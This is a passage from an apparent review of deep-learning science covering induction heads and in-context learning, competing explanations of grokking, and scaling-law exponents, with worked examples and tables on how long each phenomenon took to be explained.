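The induction head forms its keys from the last column and its query from the current token. At position 4 the query is A, and only position 2 has A as its key. So the head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, B, which makes the model more likely to predict B. A one-layer transformer can't do this, because in the first layer a key contains only the position's own token.

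The rule works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this with a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the string.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He replaced the heads' attention with idealized rules and measured how much of each head's contribution survived. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the earlier head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and also matching pairs of tokens added another 10%. The simple algorithm therefore describes most, but not all, of what the induction head does.

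### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the additional text improves the model's predictions. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

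In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared other positions, which matters because some sudden gains depend on the choice of metric.

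The models also began to make the mistakes that induction would cause. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This timing doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, points out. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer transformers then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer ones acquired it sooner. They also removed heads one at a time from small trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads.

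Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between their attention layers, which makes them much harder to analyze. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and mechanism |
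| They are responsible for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

They ran no removal tests on the large models, where such tests take a lot of computation. They also acknowledged that other heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time and matter more in a large model. To support their hypothesis, they pointed to induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One matched words between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct pattern in a made-up classification task.

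One of their results fits the hypothesis poorly. The difference of 0.4 was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one, but Brown and colleagues had found that few-shot performance improves greatly with size. The measure therefore probably misses much of what made GPT-3 surprising.

### Heads that encode the task

In 2023, two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found another mechanism. They gave a model examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and extracted a list of numbers that represents the task. When they added this list to the model's computations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performed the task. Todd's group called the list a function vector.

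In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the heads that carry function vectors, they gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled to hide the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

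Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function-vector heads by replacing their output with an average over many tasks. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so they repeated the test excluding those heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

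This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, described in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), that removing the strongest induction heads significantly reduced performance on a range of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They reconcile their work with Olsson's by noting that the two used different metrics. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss difference that Olsson had measured, although this advantage shrank as model size increased.

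Induction heads and function-vector heads may also be related. In published training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn function-vector heads, but they didn't test this by blocking induction heads during training.

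Two papers from 2026 suggest that induction heads matter more in some models than in others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* examined models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. These models relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than a standard model did, although function-vector heads remained important in all of them. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the strongest induction head from small open models. This clearly reduced copying in three of them but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. However, removing a single head is a weak test if other heads can do the same job.

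### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues approached the problem from the training data instead of the network's parts. A document usually keeps to one topic and format, which they call its concept, so a model has to infer the concept to predict later words well. A biography, for example, may go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. If a model can infer a concept from a document, it can also infer one from the examples in a prompt. By the rules of probability,

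probability of an answer = sum over concepts of (probability of the answer under that concept × probability of the concept given the prompt)

Each example makes the correct concept more probable. But a prompt is an unusual document, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and this mismatch can mislead the inference. Suppose the correct concept starts out 100 times less likely than its only rival. Each example is four times as probable under the correct concept, but the odd jumps can reduce that factor to as little as two. The odds in favor of the correct concept then at least double with each example, so after ten examples it leads by at least 10 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal with enough examples, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the mismatch can cancel.

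They tested this on a small artificial language. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning depended on the data having concepts to infer. It also appeared in LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, so induction heads can't be necessary for in-context learning in general. Larger models did better in context even when their training loss was the same, a result the theory doesn't cover because it assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly.

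Later theorists worked out how fast the inference can be. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a result that limits the error to log(N)/τ when the data come from one of N sources and the prompt has τ tokens. With 1,000 sources, the limit is 0.69 after 10 tokens and 0.07 after 100.

Real language models don't follow the Bayesian rules exactly. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads must expect their estimate after the next toss to average 60%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this requirement. The Bayesian account could still be a good approximation. It doesn't compete directly with induction heads or function vectors, because it describes the answer the network should reach, not the steps the network takes to reach it.

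### Gradient descent inside the network

Other researchers studied tasks for which the ideal answer is known. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) trained transformers from scratch on prompts that each listed inputs and outputs of a different linear function. When tested on new functions, they predicted about as accurately as least squares, the optimal method. The transformers also learned to fit decision trees and small neural networks in context.

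Within months, groups led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald showed that a transformer could do this by carrying out gradient descent in its layers. Suppose the prompt contains inputs x₁, x₂, … with targets y₁, y₂, …, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the weights η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …), so the prediction for a new input x is

η × [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …]

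A simplified attention head produces the same output when it uses x as its query, the earlier inputs as keys and their targets as values. With inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets 2 and 3, and η = 1, one step of gradient descent gives the weights (2, 3) and predicts 5 for the input (1, 1). The attention head gives each target a weight of 1 and also outputs 5. More layers can carry out more steps of gradient descent.

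The algebra shows that attention can implement gradient descent, but not that language models use it this way. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argued that they do, because in-context learning resembled fine-tuning in several respects on real tasks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objected that much of the supporting evidence came from models trained specifically to learn in context. It also found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples in a real language model. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that even untrained networks, which can't learn in context, got similar scores on the measures of resemblance. These findings badly weaken the evidence that language models learn in context by gradient descent, although gradient descent remains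 a good account of how transformers trained on regression do so.

### Why training produces the circuit

Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels, and varied the statistics of the data. In-context learning emerged when the data were bursty, meaning that once a character appeared, it was likely to appear again soon, as names do in a novel. Having many rare characters also helped. Under other conditions, the networks memorized the labels in their weights. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, didn't learn in context on this data, although LSTMs had done so on Xie's. Predicting whether a network will learn in context therefore requires knowing both its architecture and its training data.

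Gautam Reddy (2023) reproduced these effects in a small attention-only network and reduced its induction head to a model with two parameters. He attributed the sudden change to three nested computations that the network learns one after another. In 2024, Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee proved that gradient descent produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer. In their training sequences, each token depends on the one before it, and the rule for this dependence changes from sequence to sequence. The gradient is largest for pairs of positions whose tokens carry the most information about each other, so the first layer learns to attend to the previous token.

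The circuit doesn't always last. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for longer on data like Chan's and found that in-context learning often disappeared while the training loss kept falling, because the networks had come to rely on labels stored in their weights. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three language models with about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another, but the heads responsible for it kept changing. In the third model, the two strongest early heads had lost nearly all their selectivity by the end of training. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore hold only for one stage of training.

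Tests on ordinary text are at an early stage. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads in Pythia models to the training examples that promote them. In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads' induction scores mostly changed in the same direction. In one with 160 million, some heads grew stronger while others weakened, which suggests that predicting the effect of training data on a full-sized model will be much harder.

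### Tasks that were not in the training data

Xie's proof assumes that the task in the prompt is among the concepts behind the training data, so it explains how a model recognizes a task but not how it could learn a new one. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) distinguished these two abilities by training transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed list. With a short list, the networks behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior includes only the listed problems, and they failed on others. Once the list was long enough, they solved new problems about as well as ridge regression, which is optimal when any problem of this type can occur.

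Yue Lu and colleagues (2024) found the same transition in a solvable model with simplified attention. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, the number of training tasks and the length of each prompt in this kind of theory grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of training sequences grows with the square of the number of inputs.

Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, so the result doesn't yet predict what a language model will be able to learn. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, write that the field still lacks a general model and a rigorous theory. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues that, after GPT-3, researchers narrowed the definition of in-context learning to transformers that predict the next token, and have neglected other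 kinds of network.

In-context learning was first reported in February 2019 and gained recognition in May 2020. In November 2021, Xie's paper offered candidate explanations of why training produces it and why it works on unusual prompts. Elhage's paper described the induction head a month later. How long it took to explain in-context learning depends on which question about it is being asked.

| Question | Model explanation | Lag from first report | Lag from recognition |
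|---|---|---|---|
| What the network computes | December 2021 | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Why training produces it | December 2023 | 4.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Why it works on new tasks | May 2024 | 5.3 years | 4.0 years |

As of October 2026, none of the three questions has a settled answer, and only the question of what the network computes has a tested explanation, which is incomplete. Olsson's experiments provided one for small transformers in March 2022. In February 2025, six years after the first report and nearly five after recognition, Yin and Steinhardt identified the heads that matter most for few-shot tasks in larger models, but did not explain how those heads compute what the task is from the examples. The other two questions lack a tested explanation for realistic language models, so their times to explanation are censored at more than seven years from the first report and more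 than six from recognition.

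## Grokking: many explanations in four years

Researchers found out what the network computes in grokking before they agreed on why training produces that computation, as they did with in-context learning. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the long delay between memorizing and generalizing at a workshop in 2021, and named it in *Grokking* (2022).

The researchers trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The best-known run used division, with half of the 9,312 possible equations as training data. Training accuracy became almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other equations barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach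 the same level.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a task with permutations of five objects, when the training set was 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the time five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. The division run used no weight decay, though, which was a problem for later theories.

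### The algorithm inside the network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network represents numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face, and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w be 360k/113 degrees. The network adds a and b in three steps.

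1. The first layer turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the perceptron combine these with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The same method works on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The identities give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. But the neighbouring answers score almost as well, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies.

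| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, and the network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

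Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. A sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The explanation is less certain for other tasks. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended it to operations such as combining permutations, but Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks solve those tasks with a different algorithm, based on subsets called cosets.

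Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They used two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on the algorithm. The network memorized the training data during the first 1,400 passes through it. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

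The algorithm therefore formed gradually, long before test accuracy rose. But the measures can't predict a jump in test accuracy in a new network, because calculating them requires the frequencies that the network uses at the end of training. They also don't explain why the algorithm took so long to form.

### Representations, slingshots and large weights

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, attributed the delay to slow learning of a good representation. In their toy model of ordinary addition, each number has a position, and a decoder reads the answer from the sum of two positions. If the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the positions of 1 and 4 have the same sum as those of 2 and 3, so a decoder that has learned to answer 1 + 4 can also answer 2 + 3. If the positions are random, it has to memorize each pair. Their theory predicted how the representation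 develops in this model and how much data it requires. In wider experiments, they found grokking at settings between those that led to quick generalization and those that led to pure memorization.

A month later, Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, linked grokking to instabilities late in training. With adaptive algorithms such as Adam, training sometimes alternates between stable and unstable periods, and the size of the last layer's weights rises and falls with them. Without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost only at the start of one of these cycles, called "slingshots". The evidence was correlational and covered only adaptive algorithms.

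Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, blamed the size of the weights. They argued that networks generalize best when the norm of their weights is near some value w_c, whereas almost any larger norm allows them to fit the training data. A network that starts with a larger norm, w₀, therefore memorizes first. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the weights until they reach w_c, which takes a time of about

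ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

If the weights start at twice the best norm, weight decay takes about 7 units of time to shrink them to that norm with γ = 0.1, and 69 with γ = 0.01. In a small test network, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, as predicted, and the time to fit the training data didn't depend on weight decay.

Liu and colleagues also used the theory to induce grokking. They enlarged the starting weights and used small training sets, which delayed generalization on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though less dramatically than on arithmetic. They almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by holding the weights at a small norm.

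### Efficient circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) described grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. If the network learns the memorizing circuit faster but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the generalizing circuit will gradually replace the memorizing one.

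Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose that memorizing takes 1 unit of squared weight per example, while the general rule takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorizing then uses less weight than the rule for 500 examples, but more for 3,000. Varma and colleagues measured networks trained on addition modulo 113 and found that the squared weight needed for memorizing rose with the size of the training set, while the amount needed for generalizing did not.

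This led them to predict that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they kept training it on too small a subset of the data. Nobody had reported this effect, but they found it and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on new pairs collapsed when the subset was smaller than a certain size, and that size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory requires. They also found semi-grokking, in which two evenly matched circuits leave a network with middling accuracy. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it but didn't require it, and only about 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it.

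Varma and colleagues concede that their theory is incomplete because it "relies crucially on weight decay" and grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has other biases with a similar effect. They also do not explain why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

### Lazy and rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) argued that grokking is slow because the network first fits its training data lazily and learns useful features later. In lazy training, the weights barely move, so the network acts as a linear model whose features come from its random starting weights. In rich training, also called feature learning, the weights move far enough to create features that suit the task.

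They demonstrated this on a task in which the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The number of examples needed to generalize grows like D² with fixed features but can grow like D with learned features. If D is 100, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples, ignoring constant factors. With a number of examples between the two, a network can memorize them early but can't generalize until it has learned features.

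Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with one number, α, which multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so training starts out lazy. Lowering α eliminated the delay in the *Omnigrok* experiment on digits, even though the starting weights were as large as before. It also eliminated the delay in the kind of transformer that Nanda's team had studied. This suggests that large starting weights had contributed to the delay by making training lazy.

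Kumar and colleagues' networks also grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while the norm of the weights rose. So grokking isn't always caused by shrinking weights or by the instabilities of adaptive algorithms. But Kumar and colleagues don't predict exactly how much data or training time the transition takes.

A month later, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that large starting weights and small weight decay cause grokking in several simplified settings. Early training leads to a solution that overfits, and a different implicit bias later moves the network to one that generalizes. They expected the transition to be less sharp without weight decay.

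### A rounding error in the softmax

The lazy account didn't explain why, if weight decay isn't necessary, networks so often fail to grok without it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many of these failures to rounding in the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores. With two possible answers scored 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first a probability of 73%. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises this to 88% without changing the answer. The scores therefore keep growing. When the correct score leads by 20, the softmax adds 1 and e⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and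 learning stops.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with two changes. First, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks that had memorized their data but stayed at chance on new examples then grokked without regularization, even though their weights grew. Second, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly enlarges the scores. This eliminated the delay between memorizing and generalizing, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

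The rounding error may also explain why Power's division run succeeded without weight decay when Nanda's networks did not. Prieto and colleagues found that larger training sets are harder to overfit, which delays the failure, and Power's team trained on half the table, compared with 30% for Nanda's networks. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that slingshots may sometimes keep the softmax from failing completely, in which case the 2022 correlation reflected a side effect of the same numerical problem.

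### How far the accounts agree

Some of these accounts contradict each other. Kumar's and Prieto's teams observed grokking while weights grew, which contradicts any account in which grokking requires shrinking weights. Kumar's team also claims that lazy training explains the earlier results on weight norm, whereas Varma's team expects that in arithmetic tasks, something other than large starting weights slows the learning of the generalizing circuit.

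The explanations otherwise differ mainly in the level at which they describe grokking. Nanda's team described the parts that form inside one network, and Varma's team explained why weight decay then favours those parts over memorized answers. Kumar's team explained why useful features can develop late, and Prieto's team explained why training sometimes stops before they develop. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of these levels mathematically. Training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data towards one with learned features. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift.

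The slow phase is easy to reproduce in a linear model. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct weights are 1 and 0, and in every training example x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. Within 100 steps, w₁ is within about 1% of its correct value, so the model fits the training data closely. But because x₂ is always 0 in training, only weight decay changes w₂, shrinking it by 0.1% per step. On a new example with both inputs equal to 1, the error starts at 9 and takes about 4,600 steps to fall to roughly 0.1. Doubling the weight decay halves this time.

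Theorists have made this kind of argument rigorous. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression and derived bounds on the delay. In their experiments, the bounds also described the behaviour of nonlinear networks. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solved a linear model exactly and reported that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling. These models explain the delay well when weight decay causes it, but they don't show how a network learns an algorithm, because a linear model's features are fixed.

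Many different interventions shorten the delay, so each team can point to one that supports its theory, and the experiments have not settled which account is best. Smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale, stronger weight decay and Prieto's change to the gradient all work. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes another method, which amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient and can make grokking more than 50 times faster.

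Researchers still disagree about how much remains to be explained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the trigonometric algorithm and Varma's predictions as confirmed results. But *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) calls the mechanism "poorly understood", and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) says nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

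### Grokking and double descent

Power's division run also showed a form of double descent over training time. The loss on new equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again. In 2023, Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger proposed that grokking and double descent both occur because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. If training is biased toward the general pattern but networks learn it more slowly, test performance improves late. Varma's theory has the same structure but defines the bias as efficiency, which made new predictions possible.

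*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) connects grokking to double descent more exactly, using a simple model with a useful core feature and nuisance features. The model produces a delay even without weight decay, and the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularization, and the number of examples per input dimension. Near the interpolation threshold, where double descent peaks, leftover weight on the nuisance features can delay or prevent high test accuracy even when the weight on the core feature is almost correct.

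Grokking is clearest on arithmetic tasks with error-free data, while double descent in deep networks is strongest when some training labels are wrong. An account that explains both by one mechanism would have to predict which of the two curves a given network will show, and none of these accounts does so for realistic networks.

### Whether grokking is an artefact

Jeffares and van der Schaar are right that grokking depends on unusual conditions, and even *Omnigrok* calls its enlarged starting weights "a bit artificial". A second 2025 paper titled *Position*, which argues for studying layered linear models first, describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization. Xu and colleagues also conclude that it results from specific training conditions and isn't an inherent flaw of deep learning. The form of the input matters too. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit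 binary code instead of its own symbol, networks learned modular addition without a delay.

But the original experiments used ordinary starting weights. *Omnigrok* explains that arithmetic is different because a network with poor features does no better than chance on modular arithmetic, but can still classify about 95% of handwritten digits correctly. Grokking also happens outside transformers, though some researchers had suspected it was unique to them. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that results on other networks quickly overturned this idea, and Neil Mallinar and colleagues (2024) found grokking in models that aren't neural networks.

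The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a metric with a threshold can make gradual improvement look like a jump. In the linear example, if a prediction counts as correct only when its error is below 0.11, accuracy on the new example jumps from 0 to 100% while the weight shrinks smoothly. However, the threshold affects only how sudden the improvement looks. Power, Nanda and Kumar all found that the test loss, which has no such threshold, also improved long after the training loss had fallen, so the delay is real, though it occurs under narrow conditions.

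Grokking was first reported in 2021 and gained recognition with the January 2022 preprint. Nanda's team published a tested explanation of the learned algorithm in January 2023, about two years after the first report and one after recognition. As of 2026, about five years after the first report and four after recognition, the algorithm is arguably settled for modular addition, but researchers still dispute which algorithm networks learn for other group operations.

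Slow representation learning was a candidate explanation for the delay in May 2022. That October, *Omnigrok* provided a model explanation and a first test for networks with enlarged weights. Varma's predictions made circuit efficiency a tested explanation for networks with ordinary starting weights and weight decay in September 2023, about two years after the first report of grokking and 20 months after its recognition. No explanation of the delay is settled as of October 2026, so the lag to a settled explanation is at least about five years from the first report and nearly five from recognition.

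## Scaling laws, neural collapse and other cases from 2017 to 2025

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a network's loss falls as engineers give it more parameters, training data or computing power. Companies rely on them to plan expensive training runs, but nobody can yet derive the numbers in them. By contrast, theorists explained neural collapse, a geometric pattern in trained classifiers, within a year of its discovery.

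### Scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu provided the first broad evidence of scaling laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. Older theory predicted that error would be proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.5 or −1. The team found power laws, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Other researchers had already seen power laws in single applications, and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists examples from as early as 2015.

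Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of model size and computing power as well as data. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when only size limits a model,

loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

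| Resource | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.050 | 89% of its old value | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% | about 9,000-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
| Data, in older theory | 0.5 | 32% | 4-fold |

These exponents depend on how researchers fit the curve. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the floor is 2 and the loss above it falls with an exponent of 0.3. A tenfold increase then lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5, and a fit that ignores the floor gives an exponent of only 0.08. Hoffmann and colleagues, who included a floor in 2022, reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis of their results gave 0.37.

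### Where the exponents might come from

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. If the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, a network can fit them by dividing the surface into small cells. Halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells, so error falls slowly as the network grows when d is large. Their theory gives an exponent of about 4/d for model size, so an exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions. But text consists of discrete tokens, and it is unclear what surface they would lie on.

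Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested instead that a network learns many separate skills, which they called quanta, starting with the most useful. If the k-th skill matters in proportion to k^−(1+α), the loss remaining after n skills have been learned is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill also takes a fixed number of parameters, the model-size exponent is α. Learning a rare skill requires enough examples of it, which makes the data exponent α/(1+α). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the data exponent must therefore be the smaller of the two. Kaplan's measurements contradict this, with an exponent of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. Hoffmann's fit agrees better. Its model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, which is close to the reported 0.28 but not to the reanalysed 0.37.

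A third proposal is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves this overlap. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this makes part of the loss inversely proportional to width, and that another part is inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If engineers increase width and depth in proportion, the loss above its floor is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, regardless of the data.

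*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came closest to predicting an exponent from the data. Its theory applies when only the amount of training text limits the model. Tokens far apart in a text are weakly correlated, and a sample of P tokens contains chance correlations of size about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the real correlation is stronger than this noise. If correlations fall as n^−β, the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the loss of an ideal predictor that sees n earlier tokens approaches its floor as n^−γ, the exponent for data is γ/(2β).

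| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should make the usable distance 3.7 times as long and lower the loss by about 35%. The learning curves of small transformers matched both predictions within the error ranges.

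This is a real test, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the formula to fit the learning curves. But they had to estimate γ from trained models, since nobody can reliably count long sequences of words. The prediction therefore can't be made before training. The usable distance also reached only a few tens of tokens in their experiments, whereas the largest language models accept more than 100,000. The theory doesn't cover model size or computing power.

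Liu and Gore reply that these exponents describe only early training. They argue that once the model's predictions become confident, the softmax makes the loss above the floor fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, whatever the text. When they fitted the time exponent freely to four of the Pythia language models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For most other comparisons, they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients, which is a weaker test. They also knew Hoffmann's exponents in advance, so agreement with those is a retrodiction. Training large models on texts with very different statistics would be a better test, because Cagnetta's theory predicts different slopes and Liu and Gore's predicts the same one.

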